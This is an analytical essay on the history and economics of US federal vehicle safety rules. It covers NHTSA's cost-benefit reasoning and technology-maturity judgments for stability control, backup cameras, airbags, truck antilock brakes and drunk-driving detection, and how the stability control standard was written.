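NHTSA's baseline may have been too low or too high. The agency assumed that installation would stay at 71 percent after 2011, although the manufacturers' plans it relied on showed installation rising from 42 percent in 2007. If Mashaw and Harfst are right that carmakers would have reached 100 percent by 2015 at the latest, the rule saved lives only in vehicles from a few model years, and NHTSA's yearly figures greatly overstate its long-run effect. But Congress had ordered a rule in 2005, and NHTSA acknowledged that the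 plans might already reflect that order, in which case some of the 71 percent was an effect of the coming rule.

Federal agencies also have to explain why buyers and sellers would not solve the problem on their own. NHTSA conceded that "to a certain extent the market for ESC is working". It argued for a rule because some of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, such as motorists who avoid a collision or a long delay. Drivers who cause crashes rarely pay the full cost, so a buyer might reasonably decide that ESC was not worth the price. But this argument covers only a small part of the benefit. In NHTSA's low estimate, all 1,547 prevented deaths were in single-vehicle crashes, where the victims were the vehicle's own occupants. NHTSA added that Congress had required it to issue a rule regardless.

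### The truck rule and the case for leaving adoption alone

Voluntary adoption came up again in 2012, when NHTSA proposed requiring ESC on large buses and on truck tractors, the units that pull trailers. The final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* (2015), applies to buses and tractors weighing more than 26,000 pounds when loaded. NHTSA estimated that without a rule, 34 percent of new tractors and 80 percent of new large buses would have ESC in 2018. Another 21 percent of tractors would have only roll stability control, which is cheaper but does not correct skids.

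ESC would cost $585 for a tractor with neither system, $194 for one that already had roll stability control and $269 for a bus. For 150,000 tractors and 2,200 buses a year, the total would be $45.6 million. The rule would prevent 40 to 49 deaths and 505 to 649 injuries a year, at a cost of about $1 million per death prevented before other savings are counted. Because truck crashes are so disruptive, preventing them would also save $33 million to $42 million in property damage and delay at a 3 percent discount rate, which would cover most of the cost. The net cost per equivalent life saved would be $0.1 million to $0.3 million at that rate and $0.3 million to $0.6 million at 7 percent.

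Roll stability control cost slightly less per life saved than electronic stability control (ESC). NHTSA still chose ESC because it would prevent more crashes, and the extra benefit was worth more than the extra cost. The device with the lower cost per life saved is therefore not always the better choice.

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles*, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, criticised NHTSA's proposal. It accepted the engineering evidence but disputed the need for a rule when truck and bus makers were already fitting ESC in growing numbers. It argued that operators had a good reason to buy ESC, because a company whose truck overturns may have to compensate the victims. It added that courts expect more as technology improves. Anyone who fitted a car today with the mechanical rod brakes of early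 vehicles would look negligent, and operators without ESC might eventually look negligent too. In the centre's view, NHTSA needed to show why this pressure was not enough and had not tried to do so. The centre also criticised NHTSA's baseline for simply extending current trends, and its failure to consider alternatives such as driver training and devices that detect fatigue or ice.

NHTSA replied that it had no power over driver training or traffic enforcement, and that nobody had supplied data showing that the alternatives would cost less. Its own projections are the best answer to the point about adoption. When it proposed the rule, it expected about 26 percent of new tractors to have ESC from 2012, and it later estimated only 34 percent for 2018. The share of light vehicles with ESC had risen from 10 to 29 percent in three years. If the projections were even roughly right, truck operators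 would have taken far longer than car buyers to adopt ESC voluntarily.

The liability argument is also weaker for trucks than the centre suggested. The centre pointed out that rollover victims are usually a small group who can sue fairly easily. But the many motorists stuck behind an overturned truck have no realistic claim, and NHTSA counted avoiding their delays as part of the benefit. The centre's stronger complaint was that the proposal did not explain why operators were not buying a cheap and effective device.

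NHTSA's cost estimates were uncertain. According to the Mercatus Center, NHTSA estimated in its proposal that ESC would cost $1,160 per vehicle, about twice the final figure for tractors, and $113.6 million in total.

### Backup cameras

The rule on backup cameras began with the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007, named after a two-year-old whose father had accidentally backed over him. In it, Congress ordered a rule that would let drivers detect what is behind a vehicle, to reduce deaths and injuries, particularly among small children and disabled people. The rule was due by February 2011, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology* (2014).

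According to GAO's *Department of Transportation* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, NHTSA asked for early comments in March 2009 and published a proposal in December 2010. In March 2011 it held a technical workshop and then a public hearing where victims' families spoke. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, then postponed the final rule several times. In June 2013 it moved the date to January 2015, and safety advocates sued that September, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported. NHTSA issued the rule on March 31, 2014, the day before a federal appeals court was due to hear the case. The court then denied the petition as moot, according to Crowell & Moring.

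The Department of Transportation said it had taken the time to get the policy right and make the rule flexible and achievable. Carmakers had resisted the rule. According to a rebuttal by the advocacy group Public Citizen, their trade association argued in a presentation that cameras were not cost-effective, mirrors worked and ordinary cars did not need cameras. While the rule was pending, NHTSA added cameras to the features it recommends in its consumer ratings, but said this was no substitute for a rule.

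NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), requires that drivers be able to see a 10-by-20-foot zone directly behind the vehicle. It applied to all new light vehicles from May 2018. Reversing light vehicles were killing about 210 people a year and injuring about 15,000. Children under five made up 31 percent of the deaths, and people aged 70 or over made up 26 percent.

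In NHTSA's tests, cameras helped drivers avoid an unexpected object behind the vehicle. Drivers with warning sensors often ignored the sound, or paused briefly and kept reversing. Mirrors gave a view that was too small and distorted. Cars made up 57 percent of the fleet and caused 52 percent of the injuries, so there was little reason to exempt them. The agency predicted from its research that cameras would prevent 28 to 33 percent of backing crashes. This evidence was weaker than the evidence for ESC, because the agency had measured ESC's effect in crash records before issuing that rule.

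A camera would cost about $44 in a vehicle that already had a suitable screen and $132 to $142 in one that did not. NHTSA expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without the rule. Equipping the rest would cost $546 million to $620 million a year and prevent 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries. Dividing the cost by the deaths prevented gives $36 million to $48 million per life. NHTSA also counted injuries and savings, and its figure was $15.9 million to $26.3 million per equivalent life saved. That is at least 40 times the figure for ESC, even after adjusting for inflation.

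The difference comes from how many people were dying in the crashes each device targets. A camera cost less than ESC, but the crashes it might prevent were killing about 210 people a year, while about 20,000 vehicle occupants a year were dying in single-vehicle crashes when NHTSA wrote the ESC rule. An inexpensive device can cost a lot per life saved if every vehicle gets one and the deaths it prevents are rare.

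The baseline was again uncertain because carmakers knew a rule was coming. NHTSA therefore repeated the calculation, assuming that demand alone would have put cameras in only 59 percent of new vehicles.

| Share of new vehicles with cameras, without the rule | Annual cost | Annual benefit in money |
|---|---|---|
| 73 percent | $546–620 million | $265–396 million |
| 59 percent | $827–924 million | $398–595 million |

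The lower baseline raised costs and benefits by about half, and costs exceeded benefits with either baseline. The long delay also affected the total. *Regulation Review*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, notes that the annual cost in the proposal was $2.36 billion. NHTSA attributed its later, lower figure to better estimates of part prices and to many more vehicles already coming with cameras. The spread of cameras lowered the rule's cost only because fewer vehicles still needed them.

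### Why NHTSA required cameras anyway

At the 73 percent baseline, the costs exceeded the benefits by $161 million to $315 million a year. NHTSA acknowledged this but argued that the calculation left out important benefits. Many of the victims were too young to understand the danger, and most people place a high value on protecting children. The driver was often a parent or other carer, and the agency did not think it could easily put a dollar value on what such a death does to a family.

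These harms are real, but they probably would not close the gap. Claims Journal's *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Making Safer Cars* (2014), a commentary that judged the decision reasonable, raised the possibility of valuing a child's life at about $18 million, as some research suggests. If cameras protect all age groups equally, four or five of the 13 to 15 people saved each year would be children under five. Adding the full $18 million for each of them, on top of the value already counted, would raise the benefits by at most about $84 million. The rest of the shortfall would have to be covered by a higher value for injured children, the suffering of families and easier parking.

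NHTSA did not have to show that these benefits closed the gap, because Congress had already required a rule. The agency could choose how to carry out the order, and it reduced costs by giving manufacturers the full four years the act allowed and dropping a proposed requirement for screen brightness. But it concluded that it could not exempt any type of vehicle the act covered, or accept cheaper sensors and mirrors that did little to prevent these crashes.

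| | ESC, light vehicles (2007) | Backup cameras (2014) | ESC, heavy trucks and buses (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 1,547–2,534 | 13–15 | 40–49 |
| Net cost per equivalent life saved, at 3 and 7 percent | $0.18–0.45 million | $15.9–26.3 million | $0.1–0.6 million |
| Order from Congress | Yes | Yes | Only to consider it, for certain buses |

A favourable cost-benefit analysis makes it much easier to require a technology, but a legislature can require one without it. The analysis matters most when an agency acts on its own authority, as NHTSA did with heavy trucks. Congress had told NHTSA only to consider stability technology for long-distance coaches, and to issue a rule if the technology met the ordinary legal criteria. NHTSA took this to mean that it had no separate power to require ESC on coaches, so the evidence on costs and benefits had to support the rule.

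## Judging whether the technology is mature enough

A device can work well and cost little but still not be ready for every manufacturer to install. Suppliers may be unable to make enough of it, it may break down in daily use, or drivers may refuse to tolerate it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had little trouble showing that electronic stability control (ESC) was mature in all these respects, but had much more trouble with airbags, truck brakes and two devices meant to stop people from driving unbelted or drunk.

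### The signs that stability control was ready

The clearest sign that ESC was mature enough was that many vehicles already had it. It was in 29 percent of model year 2006 vehicles, or roughly 5 million at sales of about 17 million light vehicles a year. Suppliers were therefore already making it in volume, and any common fault would probably have shown up in warranty claims and complaints. Manufacturers also planned to put ESC in 71 percent of their vehicles by 2011, so they had presumably satisfied themselves that they could get the parts and that the system would last. Mashaw and Harfst note that Ford had announced before the rule that it would put ESC in all its vehicles.

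Engineers also agreed on what ESC was, so NHTSA could take its definition from an engineering society. Without a shared definition, companies might have sold quite different devices under the same name, and crash studies of one device would have been a poor guide to the others. Almost all existing systems already met the standard, so most manufacturers didn't need to invent anything to comply.

There was less evidence for cheap cars, since ESC had started in expensive ones. But ESC shares much of its hardware with antilock brakes (ABS), which most cheap cars were going to have anyway.

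### Why NHTSA required what was already spreading

These signs of maturity also supported the best argument against a rule, which was that ESC would spread without one. In 2007 NHTSA replied that some buyers would go without ESC because of its price. By 2024, in its rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), NHTSA could also cite the fact that its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) ratings alone had brought ESC and rear-view cameras to only about 70 percent of vehicles.

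The 70 percent figure shows that ratings had left a large gap by a certain date, but the gap might not have lasted. Both technologies were still spreading when the rules arrived, and carmakers knew the rules were coming, so nobody found out how far ratings alone would have spread them.

AEB is a better comparison because NHTSA had figures for how many vehicles had it and how many met the agency's tests. About 90 percent of light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of AEB, but only about 65 percent of model year 2022 vehicles met the NCAP tests for avoiding the vehicle ahead. Counting every vehicle with AEB would therefore overstate how mature the better systems were. NHTSA also doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrian braking, because the car's buyer is not the person it protects.

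The agency judged automatic emergency braking mature enough to require because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided hitting both a vehicle and a pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the agency has since proposed a two-year delay, to 2031, and that its administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Whether a technology is mature enough depends on how well the rule requires it to perform.

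### Airbags: a rule before there was a market

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) dates the first patent application for a car airbag to 1952. Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that supported an airbag requirement, and he does not claim to be neutral. No carmaker was selling airbags to the public when the government proposed automatic crash protection in 1969 or when it issued its first rule in 1970. Ford built a test fleet of several hundred cars in the early 1970s, and General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in model years 1974 to 1976.

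Fleets of that size could show that an airbag inflated when it should, but they were far too small to reveal a rare danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of cars have a crash that sets off the airbag, and that the airbag kills someone in one of every 20,000 such crashes. A fleet of 10,000 cars would have 200 of these crashes, and the chance of seeing any deaths would be about 1 percent. With 500,000 cars, the chance would be about 40 percent. With 10 million cars, roughly a year's new-car sales, there would be ten deaths on average.

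The rule kept changing. According to the Supreme Court in *State Farm*, the agency postponed its deadline to 1975 and then to 1976. In 1976 Secretary of Transportation William Coleman suspended the requirement. He accepted that automatic protection was feasible, but he expected the public to resist it and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and issued a new rule that would have covered every new car by model year 1984. Carmakers could comply with airbags or with automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes.

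Adams's rule had opponents on both sides. An appeals court upheld it in 1979 in *Pacific Legal Foundation et al*, where Wright compared the two sets of challengers to Scylla and Charybdis. Mashaw and Harfst report that Congress, in two successive budgets, barred NHTSA from spending money to enforce the standard.

NHTSA withdrew this rule in 1981, before it took effect, and the Supreme Court rejected the withdrawal in 1983. In 1977 the agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent of new cars, most of them detachable.

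The decision sent the question back to the Department of Transportation, and in 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued another rule. It required automatic protection in 10 percent of each company's cars for model year 1987, rising to all of them for 1990. The rule would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two thirds of the population had passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions. Many states passed belt laws, but too few met the conditions, so the rule stayed in force.

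Consumer demand for airbags finally settled the matter. Ford and General Motors had helped to develop airbags and then fought the requirement, but Albaum writes that by the early 1990s driver airbags had proved to have strong sales appeal. Buyers thought they were safer than automatic belts. Chrysler, which had taken the agency to court over the original rule, made them standard in its American-built cars for 1990. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats, in all new cars from model year 1998 and in light trucks a year later. By then Congress was largely writing into law what carmakers were already doing, though much of that was the result of twenty years of regulatory pressure.

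### What the airbag forecasts got wrong

In 1977 NHTSA estimated that automatic restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017, when nearly every car had airbags. The figures are not strictly comparable, because in 1977 NHTSA also counted automatic belts and assumed that few people would wear ordinary ones. Fewer than one in five people wore ordinary belts in the late 1970s, compared with about nine in ten by 2017, and an airbag helps a belted occupant less than an unbelted one.

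But NHTSA had also been too optimistic about the airbag itself. In 1984 it estimated that an airbag would reduce an unbelted occupant's risk of death by 20 to 40 percent. Once enough cars had airbags to measure the effect in crash records, analysts found a reduction of about 14 percent for unbelted drivers and 11 percent for belted ones.

The worse error concerned children and small adults. An airbag has to inflate in about a twentieth of a second, and it can kill someone very close to it. Short drivers sat near the steering wheel, unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked before a crash, and rear-facing infant seats put babies' heads right in front of the passenger airbag. For children in the front seat, the first passenger airbags did more harm than good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted more than 290 deaths from airbags inflating in low-speed crashes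 between 1990 and 2008. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers were infants and children.

NHTSA's test had contributed to the problem. The airbag had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier, which required a large airbag that inflated with great force. No test used a dummy the size of a child. In 1997 the agency temporarily allowed a gentler test so that carmakers could quickly reduce the force, and most did for their 1998 and 1999 models. The agency and safety groups also urged parents to put children in the back seat.

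Kahane later found, in a separate evaluation for NHTSA, that child passengers' risk of death in frontal crashes was about 45 percent lower with the redesigned airbags than with the first ones. The redesigned airbags protected adults about as well as the old ones had. In 2000, NHTSA issued a rule requiring what it called advanced airbags, which manufacturers phased in between 2003 and 2006. These had to pass tests with dummies representing a small woman, an infant and children of three and six. Many manufacturers met the requirement for children with seat sensors that switch off the passenger airbag when the occupant is very light.

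Despite these failures, airbags have saved far more people than they have killed. Mashaw and Harfst cite NHTSA's estimate that airbags had saved 42,856 lives by 2012, roughly 150 for each death in the IIHS count. The early design still needed correcting, because the people it saved were mostly adults and the people it killed were mostly children. But a requirement can be worth having even when the first version of the device has a serious fault, provided someone detects and corrects it.

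### The seat belt interlock

The ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front buckled up, was much simpler than an airbag. NHTSA intended it only as a temporary alternative to automatic protection, but it became the main way to comply, partly by accident. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit rejected the agency's crash-test dummy, and that blocked the tests for airbags and automatic belts. The interlock option survived because it needed no dummy, as Mashaw and Harfst explain.

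Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but that depended on drivers tolerating them, and a great many complained to Congress. A 1974 law ended the interlock requirement and banned any belt warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave Congress a veto over certain future safety standards, a power that later proved unconstitutional. Given this backlash, Coleman's fear in 1976 that the public would resist airbags was unsurprising.

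A few years of voluntary sales might have predicted the reaction, because few people would have paid for a car that wouldn't start. Track tests and a supplier's production figures would not have predicted it. ESC had passed the test of voluntary sales before 2007. Millions of people were driving with it, and they noticed it only when the car began to slide.

### Truck brakes that failed on the road

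The interlock worked as designed, but the antilock systems of the mid-1970s often did not. NHTSA wanted heavy trucks to stop in less distance without locking their wheels. Manufacturers had to fit much stronger brakes to the front axle, and nearly all of them concluded that they also needed antilock systems, which were then new on trucks. The agency considered the requirement well within the state of the art, but it relaxed the required stopping distance four times.

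A vehicle that stops from speed *v* in distance *d* slows at an average rate of *v*²/(2*d*). The successive versions compare as follows at 60 miles per hour (88 feet per second), with deceleration given as a fraction of gravity.

| Version of the truck standard | Stopping distance from 60 mph | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 proposal | 217 feet | 0.55 |
| 1971 | 245 feet | 0.49 |
| 1974 | 258 feet | 0.47 |
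| 1975 | 277 feet | 0.43 |
| 1976 | 293 feet | 0.41 |

The standard took effect for trucks in March 1975, and manufacturers and truck operators challenged it in court. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that trucks needed better brakes and noted that some trucks could easily meet the stopping distances (Ely, 1978). The problems appeared when companies began mass production and put many new parts together for the first time.

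One freight company checked a sample of its new trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices had malfunctioned. General Motors found a 59 percent failure rate in its own check. The samples were small, but there were other reports of trouble. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Warning lights flashed constantly or not at all, and some drivers disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

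These failures mattered more because the trucks had stronger front brakes. If the antilock system failed, nothing stopped those brakes from locking the wheels, so the truck might jackknife or pull to one side. It could then be more dangerous than a truck built before the standard.

NHTSA relied on assurances from some manufacturers, the lack of reported accidents caused by the antilock device, and tests of three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. Its lawyers admitted that, in the year after the rule took effect, it had not checked whether any truck complied. Ely held that the agency had a duty to make reasonably sure that its rules did not make the roads more dangerous. The court struck down the stopping distances from 60 miles per hour and required better evidence from vehicles in use before NHTSA could enforce a standard that depended on antilock. Writing for NHTSA, Levin (1978) confirmed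 to a trailer maker in *FMVSS Interpretation* that the rest of the standard stood.

The decision made it hard to gather evidence from vehicles in use, because American truck makers had little reason to buy antilock brakes once the requirement had gone. Mashaw and Harfst report that one American supplier had been making about 180,000 antilock units a year before the ruling and made about 500 in 1984. The evidence eventually came from abroad. By 1991 there were 1.5 million units in Europe and 900,000 in Australia, and manufacturers described them as generally reliable. Congress told NHTSA to reconsider the matter, and the agency required antilock brakes on heavy vehicles in 1995. In 2009 it set a stopping distance of 250 feet for most truck tractors, close to the figure it had chosen in 1971.

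The court's view of the facts is hard to fault, since devices that failed in about half the vehicles checked were not ready. But the court set out no way for them to become ready. NHTSA might have avoided this problem by requiring antilock brakes on a limited number of trucks, or by paying for a large trial, before setting a deadline for everyone. It eventually got its evidence only because other countries had kept using the device.

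### Detecting drunk drivers

Congress created a similar difficulty in 2021, when it ordered NHTSA to require technology that prevents drunk driving. Such technology could save many lives. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). That was about 30 percent of all traffic deaths.

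The law allows a system to measure the driver's blood alcohol or infer impairment from their driving. In either case, it must work passively, without the driver having to do anything, and be able to prevent or limit driving. Courts already order convicted drunk drivers to use devices that require them to blow into a tube before the engine will start. NHTSA considers these devices effective, but they are not passive.

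A public-private programme has been developing passive breath and touch sensors for alcohol since 2008. In February 2026 NHTSA reported that no vehicle in production had a system that could passively measure alcohol at the legal limit. Cameras that watch the driver are becoming common, but most detect drowsiness or inattention. The agency had one prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath for testing, but no production vehicle with a built-in breath or touch sensor to test.

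Accuracy is the hardest problem because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year and are sober on nearly all of them. NHTSA warns that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could still make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, and a simple calculation gives an even larger number. The agency cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. If a system erred on one trip in 1,000, whether the driver was drunk or sober, it would correctly stop about 127 million trips and wrongly stop about 227 million, so nearly two thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

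This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since most of a breath sensor's mistakes would involve people just under the limit, and very few would involve people who had drunk nothing. It still shows why accuracy that sounds excellent may be inadequate. False alarms matter much less with ESC, because briefly braking one wheel without need is a small nuisance, whereas a car that will not start can leave a sober driver stranded. Acting after the car has set off is no easier, since stopping it in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

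The rule was due in November 2024. By then, NHTSA had only asked the public for information, in its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an early notice that drew more than 3,000 comments. The law allows up to three more years if a standard cannot yet meet the ordinary legal criteria, but the agency's 2026 report gave no date for the rule.

The political argument over the rule has continued even though there is no device yet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026). A separate bill to repeal the mandate was in committee that spring, according to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*. In July, Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responded to social media rumours by reporting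 that the next year's cars would have no such device. NHTSA had still not issued a standard in late 2026. It is considering listing vehicles with the technology in its consumer ratings, and IIHS plans to make features that address impaired driving and other risky behaviour part of its top safety award by 2030. Those incentives could produce the field evidence that a rule would need.

### From forcing technology to codifying practice

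Mashaw and Harfst argue that experiences like those with airbags and truck brakes changed the kind of rule NHTSA was willing to write. Between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of ten court cases over its standards. During roughly the same period it won several recall cases, in which courts let it treat a part as defective if it showed that more than a handful had failed. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing major rules and relied on recalls instead, although defects cause only a small share of crashes.

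Congress eventually pushed NHTSA back to writing standards. The agency issued eight major safety rules between 2003 and 2013, seven of them on orders from Congress. In Mashaw and Harfst's account, all eight required technology that carmakers were already fitting, had promised to fit or could easily supply. They say NHTSA had retreated from forcing carmakers to develop new technology and was instead codifying industry practice. Electronic stability control (ESC), their model case, accounted for more than half of the total benefits NHTSA claimed for the eight rules.

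Side airbags are another example. In December 2003, carmakers publicly promised better protection in side crashes by 2009. NHTSA proposed a rule six months later, and Congress ordered one in 2005. The final rule covered more of the body than the promise did, but manufacturers were already working toward that broader protection.

Mashaw and Harfst conclude that the safety gains from such rules were modest and perhaps "illusory". For ESC, the size of the gain depends heavily on when carmakers would have fitted it to every new vehicle without the rule, which Mashaw and Harfst estimate would have been between 2012 and 2015. If it was 2015, and the share of new vehicles without ESC would have fallen evenly from 29 percent in 2011, then the rule added ESC to about 22 percent of vehicles in model year 2012, 15 percent in 2013 and 7 percent in 2014. Those shares add up to about one and a half times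 the 29 percent gap on which NHTSA based its estimate.

NHTSA estimated that closing that gap would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year, which is also roughly the number saved over the whole service life of one model year. One and a half times that is about 2,300 to 3,800 lives, plus some from the phase-in years before 2012. If carmakers would have reached 100 percent in 2012 anyway, only the phase-in years count. A benefit of a few thousand lives from a cheap device is real, but much smaller than NHTSA's figures imply.

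Rules that codify existing practice have fared better in court, but this proves little about which approach is wiser, because manufacturers seldom sue over a requirement they already meet. Only one of the eight rules, on tyre-pressure warnings, faced a serious challenge, and that challenge came from safety groups and others who thought the rule too weak. For the first few years, NHTSA had let carmakers choose a cheaper system that gave a warning in only about half of cases. The court struck down that option in 2003.

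The older, more ambitious rules saved far more lives. Mashaw and Harfst calculate that the standard covering seat belts and airbags, together with other standards from before 1974, accounted for about 90 percent of the lives that safety standards saved in 2012. But most of those lives were saved by seat belts, which were already simple and familiar when the government first required them, so the figure does not fully support forcing technology. The success of seat belts suggests that the most valuable rule may be one that requires a proven technology before most manufacturers have adopted it.

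Mashaw and Harfst favour earlier mandates. They argue that NHTSA need not wait until half of new vehicles have a device, and they cite insurance researchers' estimate that a federal mandate can speed up the spread of crash-avoidance features by up to six years. They also believe that the airbag industry might have disappeared without the agency's persistence, and that the long delay led to thousands of deaths.

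They are probably right about the delay, but an earlier rule would have harmed people too. If NHTSA had held to its mid-1970s deadlines, passenger airbags would have gone into millions of cars at a time when no state required child seats and children often rode unbelted in front. Coleman's trial of 500,000 cars would have exposed far fewer children to a danger nobody yet understood, while keeping manufacturers making airbags.

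## Writing the requirement and setting its level

A regulator that requires a safety device has to define the device and specify how well it must work. If the wording is too loose, manufacturers can comply with something that does little good. If the required performance is too high, a technology that seemed mature may not be mature enough to meet it. For electronic stability control (ESC), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required roughly what existing cars could do. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), it required much more, and carmakers and safety groups are still disputing the deadline.

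### Why the stability control standard defines the equipment

The ESC standard, FMVSS No. 126, combines a definition of the equipment with a driving test. The definition requires a system that can brake each of the four wheels separately, controlled by a computer that keeps adjusting to the result. The system must measure the yaw rate, monitor the driver's steering and estimate the sideslip, which is the angle between the direction the car is pointing and the direction it is moving. It must also be able to cut engine power, and it must work whenever the car is going forwards at more than 9.3 miles per hour, whether the driver is accelerating, coasting or braking.

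NHTSA thought manufacturers could get around a rule that relied only on a test. A company might tune a car without ESC to pass one manoeuvre on dry pavement, and the same car might still spin on a wet bend. Carmakers develop ESC over weeks of driving in hundreds of conditions, including ice that changes by the minute. A federal standard cannot include such tests, because nobody could be sure of getting the same result twice.

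The agency also had a recent example of manufacturers evading a test. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled with the federal government over engines that met the emission limits in the laboratory but turned off their emission controls on the highway. Under the ESC definition, a manufacturer has to pay for the sensors, computer and brake hardware in any case, so it has little to gain by programming them to work only during the test.

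Several parts suppliers objected that the definition would keep the technology from developing further. BorgWarner and Delphi listed other ways to keep a car stable, such as steering the wheels automatically or sending extra engine power to one wheel, and Delphi wanted the definition to allow any device that could do this. NHTSA replied that nobody had supplied data on whether these alternatives worked. It also insisted on braking because braking slows the car as well as turning it, and still works when the tyres are near the limit of their grip.

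NHTSA conceded that it might be holding back some future invention, but it would not give up thousands of lives a year for that possibility. Anyone with a better device could petition to change the rule. The agency made one change that carmakers had asked for. It defined ESC by the braking force at each wheel instead of by the brakes themselves, so an electric car can comply by using its motor to slow a wheel.

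### The test at 50 miles per hour

In the test, the car coasts at 50 miles per hour while a machine turns the steering wheel one way, then the other, holds it there for half a second and straightens it. The machine repeats this with larger and larger movements. The manoeuvre is violent enough to spin most cars without ESC.

A car that keeps rotating after the wheel is straight is out of control, so the test measures how quickly the rotation dies away. If *r*(*t*) is the yaw rate *t* seconds after the wheel is straight, and *R* is the peak yaw rate, the car must satisfy two conditions:

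*r*(1.00) ≤ 0.35 *R* and *r*(1.75) ≤ 0.20 *R*.

Suppose the yaw rate peaks at 40 degrees per second. The car passes if it is rotating at no more than 14 degrees per second after one second, and no more than 8 degrees per second after 1.75 seconds.

On their own, these conditions would favour a car that hardly turns when the driver steers. Such a car would not spin, but it might hit whatever the driver was trying to avoid. NHTSA therefore added a responsiveness criterion to the same test. Within 1.07 seconds of the first steering movement, a vehicle rated at up to 7,716 pounds must move at least 6 feet sideways, half the width of a typical lane. A heavier vehicle must move at least 5 feet.

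The responsiveness criterion applies only to large steering movements. NHTSA had proposed a threshold of 180 degrees, but big vehicles have slower steering, so the same movement of the wheel turns them less. The final rule instead sets the threshold at five times the steering angle that produces a gentle turn in the vehicle being tested.

Commenters disagreed about how strict the criterion should be. Carmakers' associations wanted it set below 6 feet, to leave more room for variation between test runs. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, thought 6 feet was too lenient and would let vehicles pass with slow steering and tyres with little grip. It had tested 179 vehicles with ESC since 1998, and found that some systems reacted late while others interfered too often in normal driving. NHTSA's test can exclude a system that fails to stop a spin, but cannot distinguish the best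 systems from adequate ones.

### Requiring understeer control without a test

The track test covers only oversteer, or spinning. NHTSA also wanted ESC to correct understeer, or running wide, but it had no practical, repeatable test for this and found none in the engineering literature. It expected developing one to take several more years of research.

NHTSA considered delaying the whole rule, or leaving understeer out until a test existed, but rejected both options because people would die in the meantime. It made understeer control part of the definition and required the hardware for it. The proposal had said that a system must limit understeer "when appropriate", which left much to each manufacturer's judgment. NHTSA deleted that phrase and instead required manufacturers to supply, on request, documents that explain when their systems act against understeer. These can include a diagram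 of the parts, a diagram of the computer's logic and an account of the calculations.

The understeer requirement is the weakest part of the standard under the legal test of objectivity. An engineer can confirm from the documents that a system has the hardware and logic to correct understeer, but no measurement determines how much correction is enough. NHTSA argued that the requirement was objective because it told manufacturers what kind of performance and equipment to provide. It also thought manufacturers were very unlikely to weaken a function that every four-wheel system already had. That is a good reason to expect compliance with the ESC rule, but it would not apply to a safeguard that companies could weaken to save money or please customers.

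### Deadlines, the off switch and the warning light

NHTSA phased in the requirement because carmakers redesign their models only every few years. Each manufacturer had to put ESC in 55 percent of the light vehicles it built in the year from September 2008, 75 percent the next year, 95 percent the year after and all of them from September 2011. NHTSA chose these percentages so that companies would have to install ESC only in models for which they had planned to offer it, at least as an option. It stopped at 95 percent in the third year to spare companies the cost of redesigning a few models they were about to discontinue.

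A manufacturer that exceeded its yearly target earned credits, which it could count towards a later year's target but could not use to postpone the final deadline. For example, a company building 100,000 vehicles a year needed 55,000 with ESC in the first year. If it built 65,000, it could carry 10,000 forward and would need only 65,000 in the second year instead of 75,000. This rewarded early installation and protected companies if fuel prices rose and buyers turned away from sport utility vehicles, which were more likely to have ESC.

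Most existing ESC systems performed well enough, but many would have earned no credits under the proposal because they had the wrong dashboard symbols or controls. NHTSA postponed the requirements for symbols and controls to the end of the phase-in. Its analysis showed that getting ESC into cars early was worth far more than making the symbols uniform.

Manufacturers may provide an off switch for drivers who have a good reason to disable ESC, such as being stuck in sand or driving with snow chains. ESC must come back on each time the driver starts the car. Otherwise, someone might turn it off once in the snow and drive without it for years. The only exception is for certain low-speed four-wheel-drive modes with mechanical controls that the car cannot reset electronically. A light must show the driver that ESC is off.

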